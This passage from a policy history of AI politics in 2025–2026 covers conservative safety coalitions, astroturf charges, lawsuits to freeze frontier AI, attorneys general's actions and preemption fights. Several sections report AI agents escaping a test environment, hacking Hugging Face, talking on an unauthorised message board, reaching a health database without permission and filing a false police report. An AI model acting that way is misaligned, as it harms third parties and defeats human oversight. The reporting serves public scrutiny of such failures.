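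Even so, the declaration goes further on catastrophic risk than SB 1047 did. Bannon and the teachers' union signed a call for a conditional ban on superintelligence, while SB 1047 would have let developers keep building more capable models if they took reasonable care. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that these new allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

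In February 2026 the institute also began Protect What's Human, a campaign with a budget of up to $8 million that advertised directly to voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

### Three groups for conservatives

The Alliance for Secure AI, whose legal name is Future Tech Insights Inc., predates the declaration. Its founder, Steinhauser, was an early organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. He later ran campaigns for Republican members of Congress including John Cornyn, according to the encyclopedia article *Alliance for Secure AI*. Peyton Hornberger, its communications director, told Woolf that worries about AI fall into "two big buckets": immediate harms, such as those to children, and long-term existential threats. The alliance works on both, and in March 2026 it started a website that tracks job losses linked to AI. Transformer,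 which examined the funding of Humans First closely, names no funder for Steinhauser's group.

Humans First began inside the Center for AI Safety, a catastrophic-risk organisation whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047. Allen says he started discussing the group in the summer of 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the center. Transformer reports that Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026, and that the center lent it money to get started.

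The founders wanted a nonpartisan movement with a coalition on each side. Staff at the center asked Steinhauser who might lead the conservatives, and he recommended Kremer. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the coalition on the left. In March, an early meeting in a New York church brought Allen together with Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump.

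The arrangement lasted about a month. In April Humans First became a purely conservative group led by Kremer, and the left-wing coalition began to separate from it. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the two sides worked differently and used different vocabulary. According to Transformer's analysis, criticism from conservatives close to Trump also played a large part. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left.

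Kremer then hired veterans of Trump's campaigns and turned to data centres, which people were already protesting against. The issue brought in supporters but took the group further from its founders' main concern. A neighbour can object to a data centre's noise or electricity use without having a view on whether the models trained inside it are safe.

The Alliance for a Better Future, which launched on 23 March 2026, is mainly a family-policy coalition. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, chairs its policy council, which has members from nine organisations. These organisations include the Institute for Family Studies, the American Principles Project, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Family Policy Alliance, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*. Axios and Macias (2026), in *New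 AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*, also named the Heritage Foundation, but Mitchell's article carries a correction that Heritage is not part of the alliance.

Kelly, the alliance's chief executive, told Macias that it was possible to make AI "with American values, not just Silicon Valley values". The alliance wants child-safety rules in state and federal law and opposes efforts to remove state protections. None of the member organisations that Mitchell names works mainly on catastrophic risk. But the launch video, which features parents' testimony to Congress, also includes the question "Are we going to control AI, or is AI going to control us?" Viewers could take this to be about screen time or superintelligence.

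The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026. Mitchell, Macias and Axios all report the budget, but none of them says where the money came from.

### The letter to Trump

On 15 May 2026 Humans First sent Trump a letter, signed by more than 60 of his supporters, that asked him to require tests of the most powerful AI models before release. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* reports that about three dozen of the signers were church leaders, which is roughly half of the list or more. Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser also signed, and The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Toscano and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute as signers.

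Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quotes the signers' central demand for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems. The signers compared AI with nuclear technology and aviation, and warned that it could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Catastrophic-risk advocates had given the first two warnings in California in 2024, but the signers now blamed "unelected elites", whom they accused of experimenting on the public.

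The demand was also stricter than SB 1047, which let developers decide whether to release a model. In the letter, conservatives who distrusted federal power called for mandatory federal approval before release.

In June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing programme, under which companies could share their most advanced models with the government 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to The American Conservative. The Alliance for Secure AI asked Congress to write the programme into law and make it compulsory, California Insider reported.

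The letter may have had little influence even on the voluntary programme. Axios noted that the White House was already considering ways to increase oversight. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reported that Google, Microsoft, xAI and others had already agreed to give the government early access to their models. The letter is better evidence of how a catastrophic-risk proposal could be written in populist language, and of who was willing to sign it.

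### The charge of a false grassroots movement

Critics call Humans First "astroturf", a campaign that passes off wealthy donors' wishes as the demands of ordinary people. They mean donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to identify the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Its best-known funder in this field is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, who finances Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

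The Dossier made the fullest case. Its publisher, Jordan Schachtel, also advises Innovation Council Action, and Transformer counts him among the "accelerationists" who want AI to advance with few restrictions. He wrote that Zhang and Agarwal had created Humans First to promote an agenda that conservatives would have rejected if it had come from effective altruists, and that the group's website did not name its founders. The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, said the wider movement hired a few Republicans "to claim bipartisanship" while its donors and staff remained Democratic.

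The account of the group's origins is largely right. Transformer confirms who incorporated Humans First and that the Center for AI Safety lent it money. It also found that Coefficient Giving gave the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. The Dossier puts the total above $12 million. Transformer's evidence is more credible here because Coefficient Giving is its main funder, as the article discloses, so it had no obvious reason to help the critics.

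Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that it was already independent when she joined, and that he hadn't given to the center for several years. "I'm not for sale," she told the Washington Examiner. Her claim about Humans First's funding could be true even if Moskovitz's grants had indirectly helped the center make the loan. Transformer's figures end in early 2024, so they don't settle when he last gave to the center. Humans First was independent only in the narrow sense that it was a separate legal body, since staff at the center had been looking for someone to do her job.

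She also told Transformer that the group hadn't repaid the loan and declined to say how large it was. Humans First did not answer Transformer's question about other funders, and the center did not respond. Tax records are unlikely to provide these details soon. A nonprofit that started in January 2026 and keeps calendar-year accounts would normally file its first annual return in 2027, and the public copy would usually omit donors' names.

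The claim that the movement is fake is much weaker. Allen was using "Humans First" to sum up his beliefs by May 2025, before his talks with the center. Bannon was attacking AI executives on his podcast at about the same time. The Dossier concedes that Bannon and Beck seem to have reached their views on their own, and says the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them." By that account, donors paid to organise opinions that conservatives already held, as donors do in most political campaigns.

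Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people at the New Jersey protest, some Democrats, some Republicans and some unhappy with both parties. Few knew anything about Humans First beyond its name. Residents had been fighting the data centre at council meetings before the national group arrived, so their anger was genuine. But they hadn't come to demand federal approval of AI models, so Humans First couldn't fairly count them as supporters of that policy.

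Some of the other evidence against the group is weak. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, objected that it used a progressive fundraising platform, and Berrien complained in *Fake MAGA?* that it organised protests through a left-wing network. Those facts may embarrass a conservative group, but they don't show who funds it. Logan Dobson of the political consultancy Targeted Victory claimed, apparently wrongly, that photographs of its protesters were AI-generated. The Bull Moose Project's total of $5.9 billion over six years includes nonprofit grants and left-of-centre causes in general, so it doesn't measure spending on AI politics.

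Several critics had undisclosed or commercial backing of their own. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that Targeted Victory set up a nonprofit that appears to channel money back to the firm. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of a super PAC funded by the AI industry. Their interests don't make the charge false, but anyone who judges Humans First by its backing should judge these critics the same way.

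*The AI Safety Racket*, published in the newsletter The Dossier, made a related charge against child-safety campaigns, concluding that children were "window dressing" in the push for HB 286. This 2026 Utah bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans, protect child users and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Parents testified about chatbots that had harmed their children, but the bill applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its backers were Encode and the Secure AI Project, whose chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy.

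Its strongest detail is that Encode gave $10,000 to the sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, five days before he introduced the bill. That timing looks bad, but Encode might equally have been rewarding a legislator who was already preparing a bill it liked. The bill's wider purpose was also public, since it was officially named the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act and its text openly covered frontier developers. A fairer criticism is that if supporters talked mostly about children, some legislators may have paid little attention to the duties unrelated to children.

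Campaigners can avoid the charge by saying who they are and what they want. In July 2026, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, publicly announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Humans First could have answered most of its critics by publishing the size and terms of its loan.

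### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Public Citizen, a consumer group from the left, and the Alliance for Secure AI, run by a former Tea Party organiser, sought the same court order. The other two plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

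The California nonprofits are seeking two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of the complaint. The second would stop them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

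California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court order a business to stop an unlawful practice. The plaintiffs argue that frontier development is unlawful because it creates a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the health or property of a whole community. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they object to:

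- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced models that carry catastrophic risks
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

Private plaintiffs under this law must also have lost money or property. The nonprofits answer that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

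Their evidence comes largely from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction". It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs say that the defendants are "not wrong" about these dangers.

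Public Citizen had earlier accused AI companies of hypocrisy for warning about their technology after years of resisting regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. In the lawsuit, it treats those warnings as true and as admissions, whereas McNamee sees talk of doom as a way to raise money. Treating the warnings as admissions also lets a consumer group make a familiar argument, that a manufacturer knew its product was dangerous and sold it anyway.

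The quotations show that executives took the risk seriously, but they don't establish how large it is. Altman's remark was eleven years old, and a future that goes "really, really badly" doesn't necessarily mean extinction. More recently, Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such documents, so the warning is more than publicity, but companies also list remote risks to protect themselves.

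The incidents in the complaint support a nuisance claim better than predictions do, because they have already happened. The plaintiffs write that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They also cite one agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and another's false report to the Philadelphia police. But these incidents are very small compared with human extinction, and a judge could order better safeguards against hacking without freezing the whole technology.

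The requested freeze would also be hard to administer. The court would need a way to decide whether a new model was "more capable" than an old one when the old one might still be better at some tasks. The order would not bind Chinese developers or any other company outside the case. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about suing to prevent a future disaster. By mid-November no judge had ruled on the claims.

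Another lawsuit shows how hostility to large firms can work against caution. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over a public agreement to "pace the frontier", which the users call an illegal restraint on competition. Someone who mainly fears monopoly has reason to be suspicious when market leaders agree to slow down together, though someone who mainly fears catastrophe may want them to. A court order or statute requiring the slowdown would avoid part of the problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than their own agreement.

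Public officials had already begun asking courts for such orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI over harm to children, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also asked for limits on self-improving AI.

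## What state attorneys general did and could do

State attorneys general could take OpenAI to court in 2026 because they already had the powers they needed. Every state has a consumer protection law against deceptive business conduct, and most of these laws are decades older than chatbots. An attorney general can open a case without waiting for new legislation such as SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, or the Kids Online Safety Act, which stalled in the House.

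### How a consumer protection case works

The Texas law bans "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in any trade, as Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* quotes it. California's law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both laws apply regardless of the technology involved, so they cover a chatbot company just as they cover a car dealer.

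A case often starts with a company's promises, such as telling parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers. Before suing, the attorney general can compel the company to provide documents and answer questions through a civil investigative demand or, in some states, a subpoena. If the company's internal records contradict its promise, the attorney general can sue for deception. In many states, the office then has to show that the promise was likely to mislead people, but not that the chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing for families such as the Raines to prove.

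A court can order a company to change its conduct, return money and pay a penalty for each violation. Many cases settle first, with the company paying and accepting conditions that a judge can enforce. NPR valued Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states over children's safety at $17 billion, while *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) put it at $18 billion.

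Attorneys general also write joint letters. These have no legal force, but a company that receives one learns that dozens of offices might sue it, and will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the danger.

The moratorium exempted generally applicable laws, so attorneys general would have kept many of these powers and could probably still have brought an ordinary deception case. They stood to lose the newer laws that states had written specifically for AI, and they would have had to argue with companies in court about which older laws counted as general.

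### The letters of 2025

| Date | Signatories | Recipients | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 40 attorneys general | Congress | Reject the moratorium |
| 25 August | 44, from 42 states and two territories | 13 AI companies | Protect children from sexualised and exploitative chatbots |
| 25 November | 36, from 32 states, three territories and Washington, D.C. | Congress | Reject a new ban on state AI laws |
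| 9 December | 42, from 38 states, three territories and Washington, D.C. | The same 13 companies | Adopt 16 safeguards against flattering and delusional answers |

The August letter came eleven days after Reuters published Meta's chatbot guidelines. Republicans Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina led it with Democrats Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. The letter lists 13 recipients, although one, Replika, is a product of another, Luka. Press reports counted 11 or 12. The recipients included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, so a letter about children went to most of the leading American frontier developers.

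In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), Skrmetti distinguished an algorithm that goes astray, which a company can fix, from managers who adopt rules that "affirmatively authorize grooming". The distinction matters legally because written approval is evidence of what a company knew. The 44 attorneys general (2025) combined the child-safety framing with the populist one by accusing "Big Tech" of marketing its products to everyone, "heedless of warnings". They also admitted that government watchdogs had acted too slowly on social media.

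The attorneys general made few specific demands, however. Their rule was "Don't hurt kids," and the National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged that the letter proposed no specific enforcement. Replika could answer that it agreed completely and that its product was only for adults, as 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* reported.

The December letter was much more demanding. Its 42 attorneys general (2025) blamed chatbots' flattery partly on the way companies train them. They listed several deaths that reports had linked to chatbots, and four of the six people who died were adults, the oldest of them 83. They wanted companies to do the following, among other things, and to commit to it by 16 January 2026:

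- test models for these harms before release, and publish the results
- submit to independent audits that state and federal regulators could review
- let outside researchers examine systems before release without retaliation
- recall a product if they could not stop the dangerous answers
- keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue
- protect employees who raise concerns

The attorneys general wanted several of the measures that SB 1047's supporters had sought, but to address a different danger. An audit of whether a model flatters users might not show whether it could help someone attack a power grid, but a company that had already accepted outside audits would find it harder to refuse one for other risks.

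Which attorneys general signed also depended on a letter's subject. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports that the November letter asked Congress to keep a moratorium out of the annual defence bill. By then President Trump was publicly asking Congress to limit state AI laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Fifteen of the 44 offices that had signed in August did not sign in November, and Republicans held all of them except Colorado's. Two weeks later, 12 of those 15 signed the December letter about chatbots.

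Some of the 15 may have had other reasons, and declining to sign a letter doesn't amount to endorsing the opposite view. Still, many Republicans would criticise AI companies over harm to users but would not join a letter that opposed the president. At least ten Republicans, including Skrmetti and Wilson, did sign in November. The arguments in that letter, as the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* summarises them, were about children, older people, scams and deepfakes, and did not include catastrophic risk.

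### Investigations and lawsuits over harm to users

Texas signed neither letter to the companies, but it had started investigating before either was sent. In December 2024 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened inquiries into Character.AI and 14 other companies, according to PPC Land. He relied partly on a Texas law that bars online services from sharing or selling a child's personal information without a parent's permission.

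In August 2025 Paxton sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI over chatbots on Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI's platform that present themselves as therapists. According to JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025), he was examining whether the companies had made fraudulent claims or hidden how they used people's data. Character.AI replied that it labelled its characters as fictional, and Meta that it identified its chatbots as AI. Paxton's legal theory did not require showing that a child had been injured, because deception itself can break the law, such as when a chatbot poses as a professional or a company calls a chat private and then uses it for advertising.

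Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accused it of breaking their consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). Bernard and Hendrix found that the states had filed separately but used the same lawyers and long identical passages. Five of the eight were willing to sue an AI company even though they had not signed the November letter against preemption.

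The same day, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy. A multistate investigation that began after Megan Garcia's lawsuit had found possible violations of consumer and privacy law. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the company had restricted minors voluntarily, so a buyer could lift the restrictions. A buyer would also acquire private conversations in which children and adults had described their mental health. The states reserved the right to oppose any sale. The restrictions were Character.AI's best-known concession to parents after public pressure, and the filing showed that they would not bind a new owner.

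Oregon followed on 17 November with a $2.035 billion action accusing OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents, which the Oregon Department of Justice announced in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). None of these suits against OpenAI had produced a judgment by early December.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Attorneys general got their most direct say over advanced AI through charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". In 2024 it planned to remove its for-profit business from the nonprofit's control. Members of the public usually can't sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, so the law gives that job to the attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*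 (2025) notes that Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state.

Attorney General Kathy Jennings of Delaware began her review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company, a public benefit corporation. The company's directors must weigh both profit and a stated public purpose. Jennings and Bonta also told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, changes to how ChatGPT treated people in mental health crises seem to have helped persuade the attorneys general not to challenge the deal.

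California Attorney General and OpenAI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the terms, and Delaware's are similar:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
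- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only the nonprofit.
- OpenAI must continue to take measures against "risks to teens and others".
- The company must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

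The first two terms cover dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, which consumer protection law rarely covers. They also go further than SB 1047 in one respect, because that bill left release decisions to the developer's ordinary management. The clause on teenagers is the vaguest of the six because it names no particular measure. The committee could stop a release to protect teenagers but is not required to do so.

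The agreement is weaker on enforcement. It sets no fines, and Bonta would have to take any dispute to a San Francisco court. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. Kolter was the only director who didn't sit on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The nonprofit also had a large financial interest in the company's growth. It held about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

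A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits had wanted OpenAI to hand its assets to an independent charity, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. The Not For Private Gain campaign, which includes staff from Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, called the result contrary to OpenAI's mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original plan in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). People worried about catastrophe had thus found an official who could bargain directly with a frontier developer.

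The committee has used its power at least a little. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The more serious test was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), in its September review of the agreements, rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, but advised that they did not need to stop it.

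Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. The review found no evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and a month before the deadline OpenAI had not named the second independent director. The reviewers had opposed the restructuring from the start, so OpenAI would dispute their emphasis. The review's most useful finding is that the public cannot check several of the promises, because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's powers.

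Other states could not easily repeat this bargain with another company. No charity controls Google, Meta or Anthropic, so attorneys general have no charitable mission to enforce against them.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation into the attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. This is the clearest case of a state using its enforcement powers in response to a loss of control of AI.

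About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without enough safeguards.

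Bonta wants binding orders, any profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be just $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalty.

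OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He has a point about the other developers, since Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

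Florida and the eight states had also sought limits on advanced AI, but their cases were largely about harm to users. A judge normally expects an order to fit the wrong the plaintiff has proved. Misleading parents about ChatGPT is a good reason to order honest advertising or better protection for minors, but a much weaker reason to restrict self-improving AI. Bonta's case has less of this problem because the agents' escape is itself the wrong he alleges.

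### Timing, expertise and elections

Even California acted only after harm had occurred. OpenAI's agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board since May, and Bonta sued in November. By then he could show a judge that a company had been hacked and five customer datasets exposed. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon provides no such evidence until somebody uses it. A nuisance claim can address a threat as well as a past injury, but the state must still convince a court that the threat is real.

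Deception claims have a different weakness because they depend on what a company has said. A developer that promises careful testing and doesn't do it is easier to sue than one that never promised anything. Unless another law requires companies to publish their safety plans, successful suits could lead them to say less.

Attorneys general also depend on outside expertise. Delaware hired lawyers and a financial adviser to review OpenAI's restructuring. Under its agreement with OpenAI, California can hire experts at the company's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control, so it can't use that clause to have engineers inspect a new model. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, which suggests the state would have difficulty finding such failures without the company's cooperation.

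Elections influence which cases the offices choose. At least four of the 44 who signed the August 2025 letter were running for governor at the time: Wilson, Phil Weiser of Colorado, Chris Carr of Georgia and Aaron Ford of Nevada. A candidate can explain a suit on behalf of children in one sentence and risks little by bringing it. Ambition doesn't explain everything, because Skrmetti, who led the letter, was appointed by Tennessee's Supreme Court rather than elected. But an elected attorney general has more to gain from a case about a harmed teenager than from spending months checking a developer's tests for a disaster that may never happen.

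## Later attempts at preemption and the offers made to child-safety advocates

The attorneys general sued AI companies under state laws that Congress could still displace. After the Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025, its supporters looked for other ways to override state AI laws. The compromise between Cruz and Blackburn had offered child-safety advocates only an exemption with a burden test, but by June 2026 the White House was negotiating to pass federal child-safety laws in exchange for preemption. Other negotiators separately offered catastrophic-risk advocates federal rules on frontier models to replace the state ones.

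### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption first turned to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Party leaders often attach unrelated provisions to it, and the Byrd Rule doesn't apply. But the bill needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so a preemption clause would have needed Democratic support. Trump publicly asked Congress to act, and 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose the idea. In early December 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the clause would not go into the bill.

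Congress never voted on a text, so nobody can establish which child-safety laws preemption would have spared. Catastrophic-risk advocates had more at stake than in June, because preemption could now override SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that California had enacted in September.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order works indirectly. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two of its methods. The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their funding from BEAD, the broadband programme Cruz had used six months earlier.

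In Section 8 of the order, Trump made child-safety advocates a new offer. He told his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, but not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. He made no such exception for laws on frontier models. The child-safety exception applied only to what the advisers recommended to Congress, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law, and officials could still call one onerous.

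Alan Butler, head of the privacy and civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He was right that the order did not override any state law by itself. Its effect depended on whether courts accepted the task force's arguments and whether states backed down before the courts ruled.

xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notices to the people affected. EPIC objected that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hurried the legislators, but the legislators had already delayed the act once before Trump signed his order.

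ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. In Utah, however, Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier developers, which also included protections for child users, died in the state Senate after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

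On 20 March 2026 the White House published the recommendations the order had called for, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order barred the White House from recommending that Congress displace state child-safety laws, but it did not exempt SB 53 and similar laws. EPIC called the recommendations "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". They had no legal force without legislation.

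Trump's order had also asked the Federal Trade Commission for a policy statement on state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The reasoning is that federal law already forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a state can't require a company to make its model less accurate. On 1 July the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft. Under the draft, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. Courts would decide, but even if they accepted the theory, it would be hard to apply to most child-safety and frontier laws. A chatbot doesn't become less accurate when it gives a suicidal teenager the number of a crisis line, or when its developer publishes safety plans.

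### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in the House, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), whose lawyers had criticised the 2025 compromise. Trahan wrote that the hacking capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her, so her reason for accepting preemption was a danger that catastrophic-risk advocates had warned about.

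Section 121 would have placed a three-year ban on state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists generally applicable laws, civil remedies developed by judges, and laws on how people use or deploy AI as exempt from the ban.

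Most state laws on children and chatbots would have survived the draft Great American AI Act, because they regulate a product already in use. The law firm DLA Piper made this point about companion chatbots in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, but thought the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The draft protected child-safety laws by distinguishing development from deployment and had no separate exemption for children, so a state law requiring companies to train their models differently to protect children might still have been preempted.

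In exchange, the sponsors offered federal rules on catastrophic risk. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to:

- publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risk and protecting their models from theft
- hire federally licensed auditors to check that they followed the plan and that it was good enough
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury

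Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also protected employees who reported violations, entitling anyone a company punished to reinstatement and double back pay. These provisions were close to the main demands of SB 1047's supporters in 2024, apart from the duty to withhold a dangerous model.

The offer did not satisfy Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. He thought the federal rules did not justify taking away the states' power to write their own, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act Proposing Federal Preemption* (2026). McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI also found the draft inadequate.

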